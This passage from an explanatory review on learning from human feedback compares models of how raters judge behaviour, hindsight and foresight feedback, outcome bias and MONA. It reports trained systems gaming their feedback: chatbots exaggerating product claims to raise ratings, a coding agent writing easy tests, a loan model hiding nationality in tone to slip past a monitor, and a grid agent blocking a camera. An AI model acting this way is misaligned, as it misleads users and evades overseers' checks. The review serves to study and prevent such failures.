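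They then tested how well each formula predicted choices they had not used to fit it. They measured this with a loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to each actual choice. A lower loss means better predictions.

| Formula | Test loss | Equivalent typical probability for the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

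Regret predicts people's choices better than partial return does, but neither comes close to predicting all of them. Some of the errors are unavoidable. The calculation splits a "same" answer evenly between the two clips, so no formula can do better than guessing on those pairs, and people's inconsistency limits the score further. Both are rough descriptions of how people choose, and another could fit considerably better.

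The experiment also could not separate judgements of decisions from judgements of progress. The result of every move in the game was certain, so regret and change in expected return were the same number. A participant who thought "that was a silly turn" would have made the same choices as one who thought "that van is now further away".

#### What a system learned from the choices

The researchers then divided the 1,812 preferences into training sets of different sizes. They used each formula to learn a reward function from each set, and worked out the best behaviour for that reward function. They scored the behaviour by the game's true rewards, on a scale where random driving gets 0 and the best possible driving gets 1, and counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal.

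With about 180 preferences or more, both formulas always produced near-optimal driving, although regret almost always scored slightly higher. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, regret produced near-optimal driving more often, but the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest sets. In this game, the main benefit of describing people more accurately was needing fewer preferences.

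That comparison favours partial return, since the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. Without that batch, partial return did worse than random driving, because the undetermined constant described earlier can make endless driving more rewarding than arriving. Comparisons between a clip that finishes the task early and one that keeps going help to determine the constant.

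A small game with known rules is a favourable setting for regret in some ways. Participants could see the whole map, knew what everything was worth and had practised. The researchers tried to keep the game from being too easy by designing it so that people could readily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most positions. However, the researchers also gave participants their goal, so the experiment cannot show how people judge when the goal is their own and partly unclear to them.

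Some evidence comes from less controlled tasks. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that the reward models of Christiano and colleagues learned to give credit for rewards that had not yet arrived. One would expect this if the contractors were looking ahead, although they were told to consider only what happened in the clip.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

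In 2023, Knox and colleagues examined why RLHF has worked so well while assuming that people judge by partial return, even though they may judge by something like regret. A procedure built for partial return fits a number to each action so that the clips people choose have higher totals. When the choices come from regret, the numbers that fit best are optimal advantages, which measure how far each action falls short of the best one. The developer mistakes these numbers for the reward of each action.

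If the model learns the advantages exactly, the mistake does not harm the final behaviour. Advantages are never above 0, so a system that tries to maximise their total does best by taking the best action every time. It may even learn faster than it would from the true reward, because it finds out about a wrong turn immediately instead of when the delivery goes badly. In simulations with 100 small tasks, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when it used advantages as rewards, including imperfectly learned ones.

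Errors in the learned numbers cause the trouble. Suppose the model assigns 1.5 to a move towards the destination and −0.5 to a move away, instead of 0 and −2. The gap is still 2, so the model predicts people's choices just as well. But a van that moves forward and then back now gains 1.0 per round trip. If the van treats the numbers as rewards and adds them up, it can score more by shuttling back and forth forever than by delivering anything, whereas if it picks the action with the higher number each time, it drives straight to the destination.

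If the learned rewards are all too low instead, each further step reduces the total, and a system that should keep working will try to end the task.

Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 simulated runs on small grid tasks, where they compared adding up the numbers with picking the highest number each time. The methods performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers had correctly predicted the better method from whether a round trip could earn a positive total. In the other two, both methods did nearly as well as possible.

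The researchers suggest extending the training clips past the end of the task, where there is nothing more to gain or lose, to give the model a fixed point of comparison. This moved the highest number in each situation closer to 0, but not all the way. They consider it simpler to treat the numbers as advantages and choose the highest.

In these tests, a computer made the choices by following the regret formula exactly. Real people follow it loosely, so the numbers learned from their choices would be a mixture of reward and advantage, and the simulations do not show how a system trained on such a mixture would behave. The same concern applies to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot as if the conversation ended after each answer, which avoids adding scores up. A developer who added up the same scores over a whole conversation could accidentally reward the chatbot for dragging the conversation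 out or cutting it short.

### When the rater is wrong about the world

Regret relies on V\* and Q\*, which describe the real environment. Using it as an account of human choice therefore assumes that raters know how the environment works and what the best behaviour in it would be. Marklund and Van Roy object that people often want AI systems because they do not know the best way to do something.

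The paper illustrates the problem with a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. Each step carries a penalty of 1. In clip A the robot takes one step and ends at the left edge. In clip B it takes two steps and gets closer to the treasure. A rater who considers the left edge a dead end will prefer clip B, even though its total penalty is twice as large. But a rater who believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer clip A.

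Suppose the rater wants the robot to reach the treasure and chooses clip A because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around. If a learning system is given the true layout and built on the assumption that the rater knows it too, it can explain this choice only by concluding that the rater wants the robot to go left. It infers a large reward on the left, and the robot keeps pushing against the wall.

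With bootstrapped return, the system uses the rater's choices to learn both a reward for each step and the rater's estimate of what follows each end position. It can then explain the choices by the rater's optimism about the left edge, without concluding that the rater values being there. The system can separate the two because the estimate counts only once, at the end of a clip, while rewards count at every step. When two clips end in the same place, the estimates cancel and the choice depends only on the rewards.

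#### What the theorem assumes

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function captures what the person wants over the long run. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the future they imagine following it to the one they imagine following the other.

The second assumption is quite demanding, because the person has to judge every clip using one consistent picture of how the world works and how the system will behave. In that picture, the effects of the starting position also have to fade eventually, so nothing in a clip can permanently change the long-run pattern of events. If both assumptions hold, some combination of rewards and estimates will reproduce the person's preferences between clips, and the rewards in any such combination will rank futures as the person does. This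 holds even if the person's picture of the world is completely wrong.

The theorem concerns tasks that go on forever, where adding a constant to every reward does not change which future is best. It therefore does not solve the problem of the van that never delivers. It also assumes that raters see everything relevant and that watching a clip does not change their beliefs. But a person who saw the robot bump into the left wall would presumably stop believing that the grid wraps around.

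Bootstrapped return also fails to help if people really do choose by regret and are mistaken about the world. Marklund and Van Roy work out what would happen with unlimited data for each combination of how people choose and what the learning system assumes:

| How people actually choose | System assumes partial return | System assumes regret | System assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
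| By partial return | Learns the goal | May not | Learns the goal |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | Learns the goal | Learns the goal | Learns the goal |
| By regret, with mistaken beliefs | May not | May not | May not |
| By bootstrapped return | May not | May not | Learns the goal |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in the table, since it succeeds wherever either of the others does and in one further case. The third row is still a serious gap, because a rater who judges a good decision to be bad after misunderstanding its consequences will mislead all three systems. A rater who misjudges where a chatbot's advice will lead makes much the same mistake.

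#### What it would take to learn both

Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid of 25 squares. One believed the walls were solid, and the other believed the robot could pass through them and come out on the far side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both.

It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons per person to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. This would take someone 12 to 21 hours at the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues reported for their contractors. The researchers had made the problem harder by leaving out pairs of clips that ended in the same place. Using only those pairs sped up learning, especially when the simulated person's estimates of the future were large compared with the rewards. A developer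 can arrange for two clips to end in the same place in a simulator, but this is less practical with recordings of real events.

The simulated people were designed to follow the bootstrapped formula, so these tests cannot show whether real people follow it. The human data from the van game do not settle the question either, because participants had learned the rules thoroughly and so held few of the mistaken beliefs that would make their forecasts differ from the true values. A direct test would require teaching two groups different rules for the same game, then checking whether their choices differ as bootstrapped return predicts.

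### Changing what people judge

A developer could also try to influence people to judge clips according to a chosen formula. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports five experiments on this, by a group that includes several of the researchers who ran the van studies. In each experiment, some participants received help or instructions intended to move them towards a particular formula, while a control group judged clips without it. All participants had learned the true rewards beforehand, and these rewards stayed the same.

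The table shows how often people chose the clip with the better score under the target formula. The last column shows whether the system drove well more or less often after learning from the influenced choices than after learning from the control group's. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test.

| What the researchers changed | Target formula | Match in the control group | Match after the change | Learned behaviour |
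|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Showed the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Trained people in the same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Trained people in the same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Trained people, then switched games | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Trained people, then switched games | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
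| Reworded the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

The fifth experiment, which involved chance, had a different pair of targets and comes later.

#### Showing people the numbers

In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's partial return, labelled as its score. Another saw each clip's regret, labelled as an opportunity cost and explained as the minimum amount of money lost by not taking the best route. Nobody told either group to use these numbers. About 40 people in each group judged 35 to 50 pairs of clips by answering the question "Which shows better behavior?"

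Both groups' judgements moved strongly towards the number on their screen. A developer could not normally use this method, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the feedback is supposed to reveal. But the result shows how easily a display can change what people judge. A developer who puts a running score beside each clip may be collecting judgements of the score. The three groups judged different pairs of clips, which could explain some of the gap between them. The next experiments avoided this problem by giving every group the same 500 pairs.

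#### Training people to use a formula

In the second experiment, ten people per group learned to calculate either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most that the van could still earn. For clips that start in the same place, comparing biggest possible final scores is equivalent to comparing regret. Participants worked through examples, judged practice pairs and received corrections, and the instructions warned them against using the other formula. In the real task, their question named the quantity they had learned, whereas the control group was asked only which path it preferred, so the experiment tested training and explicit wording together.

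Training moved both groups' choices closer to the formula they were taught. The system then learned better behaviour from the group trained on regret, but worse behaviour from the group trained on partial return. The researchers attribute the worse result to partial return's inability to identify the rewards, including the constant that decides whether finishing is worthwhile. They write in their conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards, but their results for partial return in the original game contradict this. Choices that fit a formula may still lack the information the developer needs. Untrained people who looked ahead may have revealed something useful about the goal that trained people had learned to leave out.

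The trained participants noticed the difference too. Those who had learned regret rated their agreement with the rule at 6.3 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those who had learned partial return averaged 4.2, which means they often chose clips they did not think were better.

#### Carrying the training to a new game

The third experiment is closer to real conditions, where nobody knows the true reward for the task of interest, so training has to use a different task. Participants learned a formula in the van game and then judged a spaceship game with different penalties. The penalty was 5 for moving through open space and 15 for crossing an asteroid field, and a gold nugget was worth 3.

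After people were trained to choose by partial return, 86.3% of their choices matched it, compared with 60.0% in the control group. Training people to choose by regret made no measurable difference, with 72.6% of choices matching it, compared with 72.9% in the control group.

The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game was too tiring. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. On a scale where 7 meant very difficult, people trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 for people trained on partial return. They rated their ability to work out the quantity they were trained on at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0. When people stayed in the original game, these ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of training.

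Fatigue is probably not the whole explanation, since 2.4 out of 7 is still towards the easy end. The lower confidence in calculating regret may matter more. To find the score so far, a person only has to add up what they just saw, but to find the biggest possible final score, they have to work out the best route from where the clip ends, on an unfamiliar map with unfamiliar costs. There was also less room for improvement because the control group's choices already matched regret fairly often.

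The system learned better behaviour from the group trained on regret, even though that group's choices fitted regret no better than the control group's. With ten people per group and no statistical test of the learned behaviour, this difference could be due to chance.

#### Rewording the question

Changing the question is far cheaper than training people. In the fourth experiment, three groups of nine people each saw a different one:

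- "Which path do you prefer?" was the control.
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" aimed at partial return.
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" aimed at regret.

Asking about immediate outcomes raised the match with partial return by about 10 points, but the value of the van's final position still influenced people's choices. Asking about decision-making did not raise the match with regret. One plausible reason is that people asked which path they prefer are already thinking about something like decision quality.

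The fifth experiment added tunnels that carried the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one was worth the risk when the van was far from the destination, but not when it was close. A good decision could therefore have a bad result, which let the researchers target regret and change in expected return separately. They used the same question about decision-making for regret, and "Which path do you prefer to start with?" for change in expected return.

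Neither question shifted people significantly towards its target, and the second shifted them significantly towards regret instead. The researchers had chosen their wording with some care, and for the fourth experiment they had proposed several questions and voted on them. If people who study these formulas cannot predict how raters will read a question, a developer should try the wording on raters before relying on it.

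#### How much weight the results can bear

All but the first of these experiments had nine or ten people per group. The statistical tests treated each choice as a separate observation, but one person's 50 choices are likely to resemble each other, so the results are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 participants in the second experiment and 33 of 60 in the fourth for misunderstanding the game or making an obviously wrong choice. In the second, they excluded nine of the 19 people in the control group and nine of the 19 trained on partial return, but only one of the 11 trained on regret. Learning to calculate regret may have taught people the game more thoroughly, or the difference may be due to chance. Either way, the experiment compared nearly everyone trained on regret with only the roughly half of each other group who passed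 the checks.

### What people do by default and what they can calculate

The control groups are a useful check on the original van study, because nobody had pushed them towards either formula. In all four experiments without chance, their choices matched regret more often than partial return, by between 7 and 15 percentage points. The participants were new, but some of the researchers were the same, and so was the game, except for one group that judged the spaceship game.

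People can judge which clip has less regret without calculating it in their heads. Someone can see that a van has turned back for no reason without knowing that its position was worth 48. A rough sense that one clip is more sensible is enough when the other contains an obvious blunder. It is less reliable when both contain small mistakes and the rater has to decide which is worse. In the spaceship experiment, people leaned towards regret without instruction and did no better when they tried to calculate it, which is consistent with this account.

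People do not seem to judge clips by partial return when left to themselves, but they can calculate it accurately when told to, even in a game they have just learned. To do so, they set aside their own view of which clip is better. In the spaceship game, people trained on partial return agreed with their rule less than those trained on regret did (4.8 versus 6.6 out of 7), as was also true in the van game.

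A developer who wants judgements of decisions may therefore learn more from raters' intuition than from their calculations. The researchers suggest training people to estimate regret quickly and intuitively, but did not try it. They also suggest collecting separate sets of judgements for different formulas, because each provides information the other lacks. For example, judgements of results can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judgements of decisions can show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

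## Judging results after they are known and predicting them beforehand

A rating given at the end of a conversation is often partly a prediction. Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot which television to buy, and the shop asks for a rating as soon as the chat ends. The customer can tell from the conversation whether the chatbot was polite and clear. To judge whether it was useful, they have to predict whether they will be happy with the television.

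The chatbot also supplies much of the information behind the prediction. A customer who is told that a television has 8K resolution will expect a very sharp picture whether or not the claim is true. Exaggeration increases ratings and is easier than finding a better television, so training on those ratings can teach the chatbot to raise customers' expectations.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

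*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of estimating how well things will go for someone after a conversation. Both estimate the person's utility, the discounted total of the rewards they receive over some later period.

Foresight value = E_{s ∼ b(z)} [U(s, z)]

Hindsight value = E_{s ∼ w} [U(s, z)]

Here s is the state of the world, such as which televisions really have 8K resolution, and z is the person's state of mind when the conversation ends. U(s, z) is the expected utility of that combination. *Foresight value* averages U(s, z) over b(z), the person's own beliefs about the world. *Hindsight value* instead uses w, the probabilities given by a separate world model, a program that predicts what will happen.

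Both formulas include z because what people hear affects what they do. In the hindsight calculation, a misled customer still buys the wrong television, but the calculation then uses the world model to determine what the customer actually gets.

Suppose a purchase is worth 1 to the customer if the television has 8K resolution and −1 if it does not. The product listing does not include the resolution, and the chance of 8K is 20% according to the world model. If the chatbot claims that the television has 8K, the customer is 90% sure of it and buys. The foresight value is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the chatbot admits that the resolution is not listed, the customer does not buy and both values are 0. Foresight feedback therefore favours the false claim, while hindsight feedback favours the honest answer. A more emphatic claim could raise the customer's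 confidence, and with it the foresight value, but the hindsight value would stay the same because the chance of 8K would still be 20%.

This works only if the world model does not rely on the chatbot's claims. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the information the world model uses to predict outcomes. The predictions may still be wrong, but the chatbot cannot improve its score by causing the errors.

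Raters who judge in hindsight also see results only up to some point. A customer who has owned a television for a week does not know whether it will break within a year. Liang and colleagues show that the possible error from stopping early shrinks quickly as the rater sees more steps, if later rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, events after step 10 could change the comparison between two options by up to 3.1, and events after step 50 by less than 0.05. If the factor is close to 1, the rater has to see many more steps to keep the possible error this small.

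### Training on simulated outcomes

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice in order to collect their ratings would be hard to justify. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcomes, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation:

1. A simulated customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asks the chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see.
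2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves.
3. The world model supplies the outcome, such as whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. A judge compares this visit with a visit to another shop, and the researchers train the chatbot on the judge's choices in the usual way.

For comparison, they trained other chatbots on immediate feedback, which omits the third step. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, recommending restaurants and advising on courses.

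The training feedback came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. The model played the customer, the world model and the judge. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of shops, and the majority agreed with the simulated judge every time. With only ten pairs, the majority's true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%. A majority vote also does not show how many people disagreed. Liang and colleagues do not report separate figures for judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome.

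The researchers scored each customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that did not meet the requirement. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. Simulated customers gave one small model trained on immediate feedback an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their true utility averaged −0.71. Training the same model with hindsight instead raised true utility to 0.18. When the small model itself served as the world model, true utility was 0.12, so even rough predictions of the outcome helped.

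The simulated customers learned only about the product they had bought, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot recommended one for $950 without mentioning another for $770 that also had them. A customer who learns only that the $950 dishwasher has adjustable racks has no reason to complain, because they don't know they could have spent $180 less. The customer receives the full information in what the researchers call oracle hindsight.

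### Human shoppers' ratings before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues also tested two of their trained chatbots with 200 people, who each took part in one of ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Everyone received a requirement, chose from a few set questions, read replies that the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy.

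They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing received no new information. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
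| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A simulated judge gave the training feedback, so the difference between the chatbots does not show what would happen if developers trained on real people's hindsight. The direct evidence about people is that their average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65. Rating twice does not explain the fall, because the other group also rated twice and its average hardly changed.

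People's immediate ratings of the chatbots were almost identical, so on average people could not tell which chatbot had served them better. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. Asking more people for immediate ratings would not have revealed the problem.

The experiment was a fairly easy test of hindsight. The outcome was a single fact, whether the product met an absolute requirement, and participants learned it within minutes. They did not spend money or live with the television. Unlike real shoppers, who can read reviews or check a product page, they had no independent way to check a claim. The results show that people lower their ratings when they discover that a claim was false. The results are weaker evidence of how people judge consequences that are uncertain, gradual or partly their own doing.

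### Ratings of real conversations

Less controlled evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They used a language model to flag conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Users gave the flagged conversations a higher share of thumbs up than average.

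Ratings fell well below average when the conversation contained signs that a user had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, for instance by sending a partner a message the chatbot had written. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Waiting for the outcome helps only if the rater learns what it was. Many people who regretted a message had seen how the other person reacted, whereas people with a false belief mostly went on believing it.

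The researchers often identified harmful actions by expressions of regret, which partly explains the low ratings for those conversations. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies. Sharma and colleagues separately tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the responses it scored highest had little effect on the problem, so a tendency in raw ratings does not always fully carry over to a reward model.

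### How accurately people predict value

In these studies, a chatbot may have misled the rater. People might predict well when nobody is influencing them. Testing this requires a task in which researchers can calculate the right answer, such as a board game.

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, showed 238 people the rules and an empty board for unfamiliar variants of noughts and crosses. Participants estimated the chance of a draw and the chance that the first player would win if there was no draw. These estimates give the first player's expected payoff. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, someone who expects a draw 20% of the time and a first-player win in 75% of the other games predicts a payoff of 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 0.4.

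The researchers could calculate the payoff under perfect play for 78 of the 121 games. People's average estimates explained 62% of the variation in those payoffs, a correlation of about 0.79. That is quite good for people who had never played the games, and they usually identified which player had the advantage. One person's estimates would normally be less accurate than these averages over many people.

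Participants agreed with one another more closely than they agreed with perfect play. Across all 121 games, the average estimates from one half of the participants explained 82% of the variation in those from the other half. Collins and colleagues matched people's estimates almost as closely with a simple model that simulates about six games between players who look one move ahead. Models that looked further ahead matched them less well.

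So people may have been predicting how a game would go between ordinary players. A game that the first player can always win may be fairly even between beginners who don't know how to force the win. If people were predicting ordinary play, part of the gap between their estimates and the calculated payoffs comes from a different assumption about who is playing, as with the rater's own forecast in bootstrapped return.

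The same difficulty affects chess, where players' assessments of positions can be checked against strong programs called engines. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) compares an engine playing at a rating of 1500 with human games at 1500 to 1520. From positions with the same estimated chances, the engine turned an advantage into a win more reliably than people did. To allow for this, the paper lowers one score obtained by engines from 0.71 to 0.63 for human play. A player who rates a position less highly than an engine does may therefore be right about their own chances. Anyone who checks human value judgements against an engine has to decide whose play those judgements were meant to predict.

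#### Experts' predictions about research ideas

Research is closer than board games to the long tasks that developers want AI systems to do, since board games have fixed rules and quick results. Experts also find research results hard to predict. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took 43 proposals for research on language models, 19 written by human experts and 24 by an AI system. Experts had already scored the proposals in an earlier study. The researchers recruited 43 people to carry out the projects, and new experts scored the results without knowing whether a person or the AI system had written each proposal.

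| Effectiveness, from 1 to 10 | Predicted from the proposal | Judged from the results |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |

The experts' average prediction was almost exactly right for human ideas but almost two points too high for AI ideas. They predicted that the AI ideas would score well above the human ideas. The AI ideas actually scored lower, though this difference could be due to chance.

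Experts can be accurate on average without being able to pick out the good projects. Si and colleagues found that an idea's scores before and after the work were, in most cases, only weakly correlated. This is partly because reviewers disagree, and different people scored the proposals and the results, with only a few reviewers per project. Also, those who read a proposal often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting that would be, while those who read the finished paper could see weak results and missing comparisons.

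The people carrying out the projects also replaced human evaluations with automatic ones for six of the AI ideas, which made those studies less convincing, but leaving these six out did not change the conclusions. More generally, the AI system may have written proposals that raised expectations higher than the ideas deserved, as the shopping chatbot did with televisions. The experiment does not show why the experts overrated the AI ideas.

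### Delay, luck and outcome bias

The research experiment also shows that waiting for results can be slow and expensive. Carrying out an idea took 103 hours on average, within a limit of three months. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, this comes to about $2,700 per idea before computing costs and reviews. A developer who wanted thousands of such judgements would probably have replaced the system being judged by the time they arrived. Delay also makes it harder to tell which earlier action caused a result. If someone's finances improve a year after they talked to a chatbot, its advice may have had little to do with the improvement.

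Luck can also lead raters to prefer worse advice. Suppose one piece of advice works out well 80% of the time and another 60%. If a rater sees one result of each, the better advice has the better result in 32% of cases, the worse advice in 12%, and the results are equally good in the rest. The rater will therefore prefer the worse advice in more than a quarter of the comparisons that have a winner, even if they judge every result correctly.

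People tend to treat a lucky result as evidence of a good decision, which is called *outcome bias*. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) is the classic demonstration. In five studies, students read about medical decisions and gambles that other people had made under uncertainty, and how they turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the outcome was no evidence of whether the decision had been sensible at the time. Even so, they rated the thinking as better, or the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good.

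The first of those studies had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with a preregistered plan. They recruited 692 people online and dropped the original design, in which the same person judged decisions with different outcomes. They found the bias again, in the same direction. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists this as the only recorded replication of the 1988 work and classifies it as successful.

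Hiding the outcome may not be enough to remove outcome bias. Lewis and Simmons (2019) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when the chances are already high. They suggest that outcome bias can operate beforehand, when people consider how a decision is likely to turn out. If so, a rater who judges an action in advance might give it too much credit when the system was already in a safe position and too little when the action improves a bad one.

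The effect of outcome bias depends on how a developer uses the ratings. If the developer averages ratings over many results of the same choice, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the average shows how well the choice tends to work. For this purpose, raters should judge each result by how good it was. The bias does more damage when there is only one result per choice, or when the developer treats the rating as a judgement of the system's reasoning. Simulation helps because a developer can generate several outcomes for the same conversation and average them. A developer who also wants a rater's view of the decision should ask for it before revealing the result.

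### Approving plans in advance

Results can also mislead because the system being trained has arranged them. A programming agent that writes its own tests can pass all of them by writing easy ones. A reviewer who judges the work afterward and sees only that every test passed will think the agent did well.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose preventing this by rewarding each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

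r(s, a) + the expected total of later rewards

Under MONA it maximises only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training considers only the current step, as with a discount factor of 0, so any planning comes from the overseer's estimate. This resembles the earlier suggestion of treating people's preferences as advantages and picking the action with the highest advantage at each step, but the purpose here is to prevent cheating.

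In ordinary training, an agent can gain by writing easy tests, because they make it easier to earn a reward for the code it writes next. Under MONA, the agent's reward for writing tests depends only on what the overseer thinks of the tests. If the overseer sees no use in easy tests, the agent gains nothing by writing them, even if the overseer would never have recognised the trick. The agent can still plan far ahead, but training encourages only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

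#### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial tasks. They gave both methods the same rewards and changed only whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

In the programming task, a language model wrote tests and then code. Another model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but too simple, and code that passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate ones.

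In the loan task, a model summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Changing only the nationality in an application then greatly reduced the model's accuracy. The same change made no difference to the model trained with MONA, which performed about as well as possible without using nationality.

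In the last task, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to obstruct the camera's view with one of the two blocks so that it could push both in and collect the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in only one.

#### How much depends on the overseer

The language-model experiments required little foresight from the overseer. Both tasks had only two steps, and the graders checked a few simple properties of the first step. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the results did not noticeably change. The short horizon therefore seems to explain most of the result in the loan task.

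The grid task tested foresight more directly. The researchers calculated a perfect forecast from an agent that already behaved as intended, then added random errors to simulate a worse overseer. The MONA agent failed the task more often as the errors grew. Letting it consider a few more steps of future reward restored its performance, but with too many steps it learned to block the camera. An intermediate number of steps worked well even when the errors were large.

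A developer would find it hard to choose that number without knowing what cheating looks like, and MONA is meant for cases where the developer doesn't know this. The added errors were also random, whereas a person's errors may all be biased in the same direction, especially if the agent can influence them.

In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on results instead of predictions. In the loan task, they had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and scored the summary on whether that decision was correct. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the fixed copy to the correct decision. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on the results of carrying it out.

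Farquhar and colleagues also compare different ways of predicting. An overseer could ask whether an action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. This is among the safest options, but it limits the agent to plans that the overseer could complete. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers should more often assume the agent will carry on, and predict how useful the action will be without watching what the agent does next.

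#### Where the two proposals disagree

Farquhar and colleagues present their loan result as a warning about the kind of hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues use. The simulated customer in the shopping task acts on what the chatbot says, much as the fixed model acts on the summary. Keeping the conversation out of the world model stops the chatbot from making a bad television look good, but the chatbot can still steer customers towards purchases that will look good in whatever the judge sees, as happened with the $950 dishwasher.

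However, MONA does not solve the problem that Liang and colleagues set out to address. An agent can make a false claim about a television in one step, and an overseer who approves the claim in advance has made the same mistaken prediction as the customer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence the approval itself. They note that letting the agent justify its action can make such influence more likely, though the justification might also help the overseer predict the action's results.

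Whether raters should give feedback before or after seeing the results depends partly on whether the system can affect the evidence they will see later. A shop's chatbot cannot change a television's resolution, so checking the purchase afterwards is fairly safe. An agent that writes its own tests controls the later evidence, so it is safer to judge the tests before seeing the score.

Requiring approval in advance can also keep a system from learning good actions that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it, so a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct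 most cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues used language models and calculated scores as overseers, so their experiments do not measure how well people could oversee the work. The reviewers' weak predictions about research ideas suggest that people would find this difficult for long projects. Farquhar and colleagues advise dividing the work into steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. Smaller steps are easier to inspect, but more of the project remains after each one, so the overseer has to predict further ahead to judge whether the step was useful.

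## Rewarding, advising and demonstrating single actions

Trainers who watch an agent act and press a key for "good" or "bad" after each move may have less than a second to judge it, whereas an overseer who approves a plan in advance has time to think. The agent can start improving immediately, but its designer has to decide what each press means. If the designer treats praise as a reward to be collected, the agent may learn to avoid finishing its task so that it can keep collecting praise.

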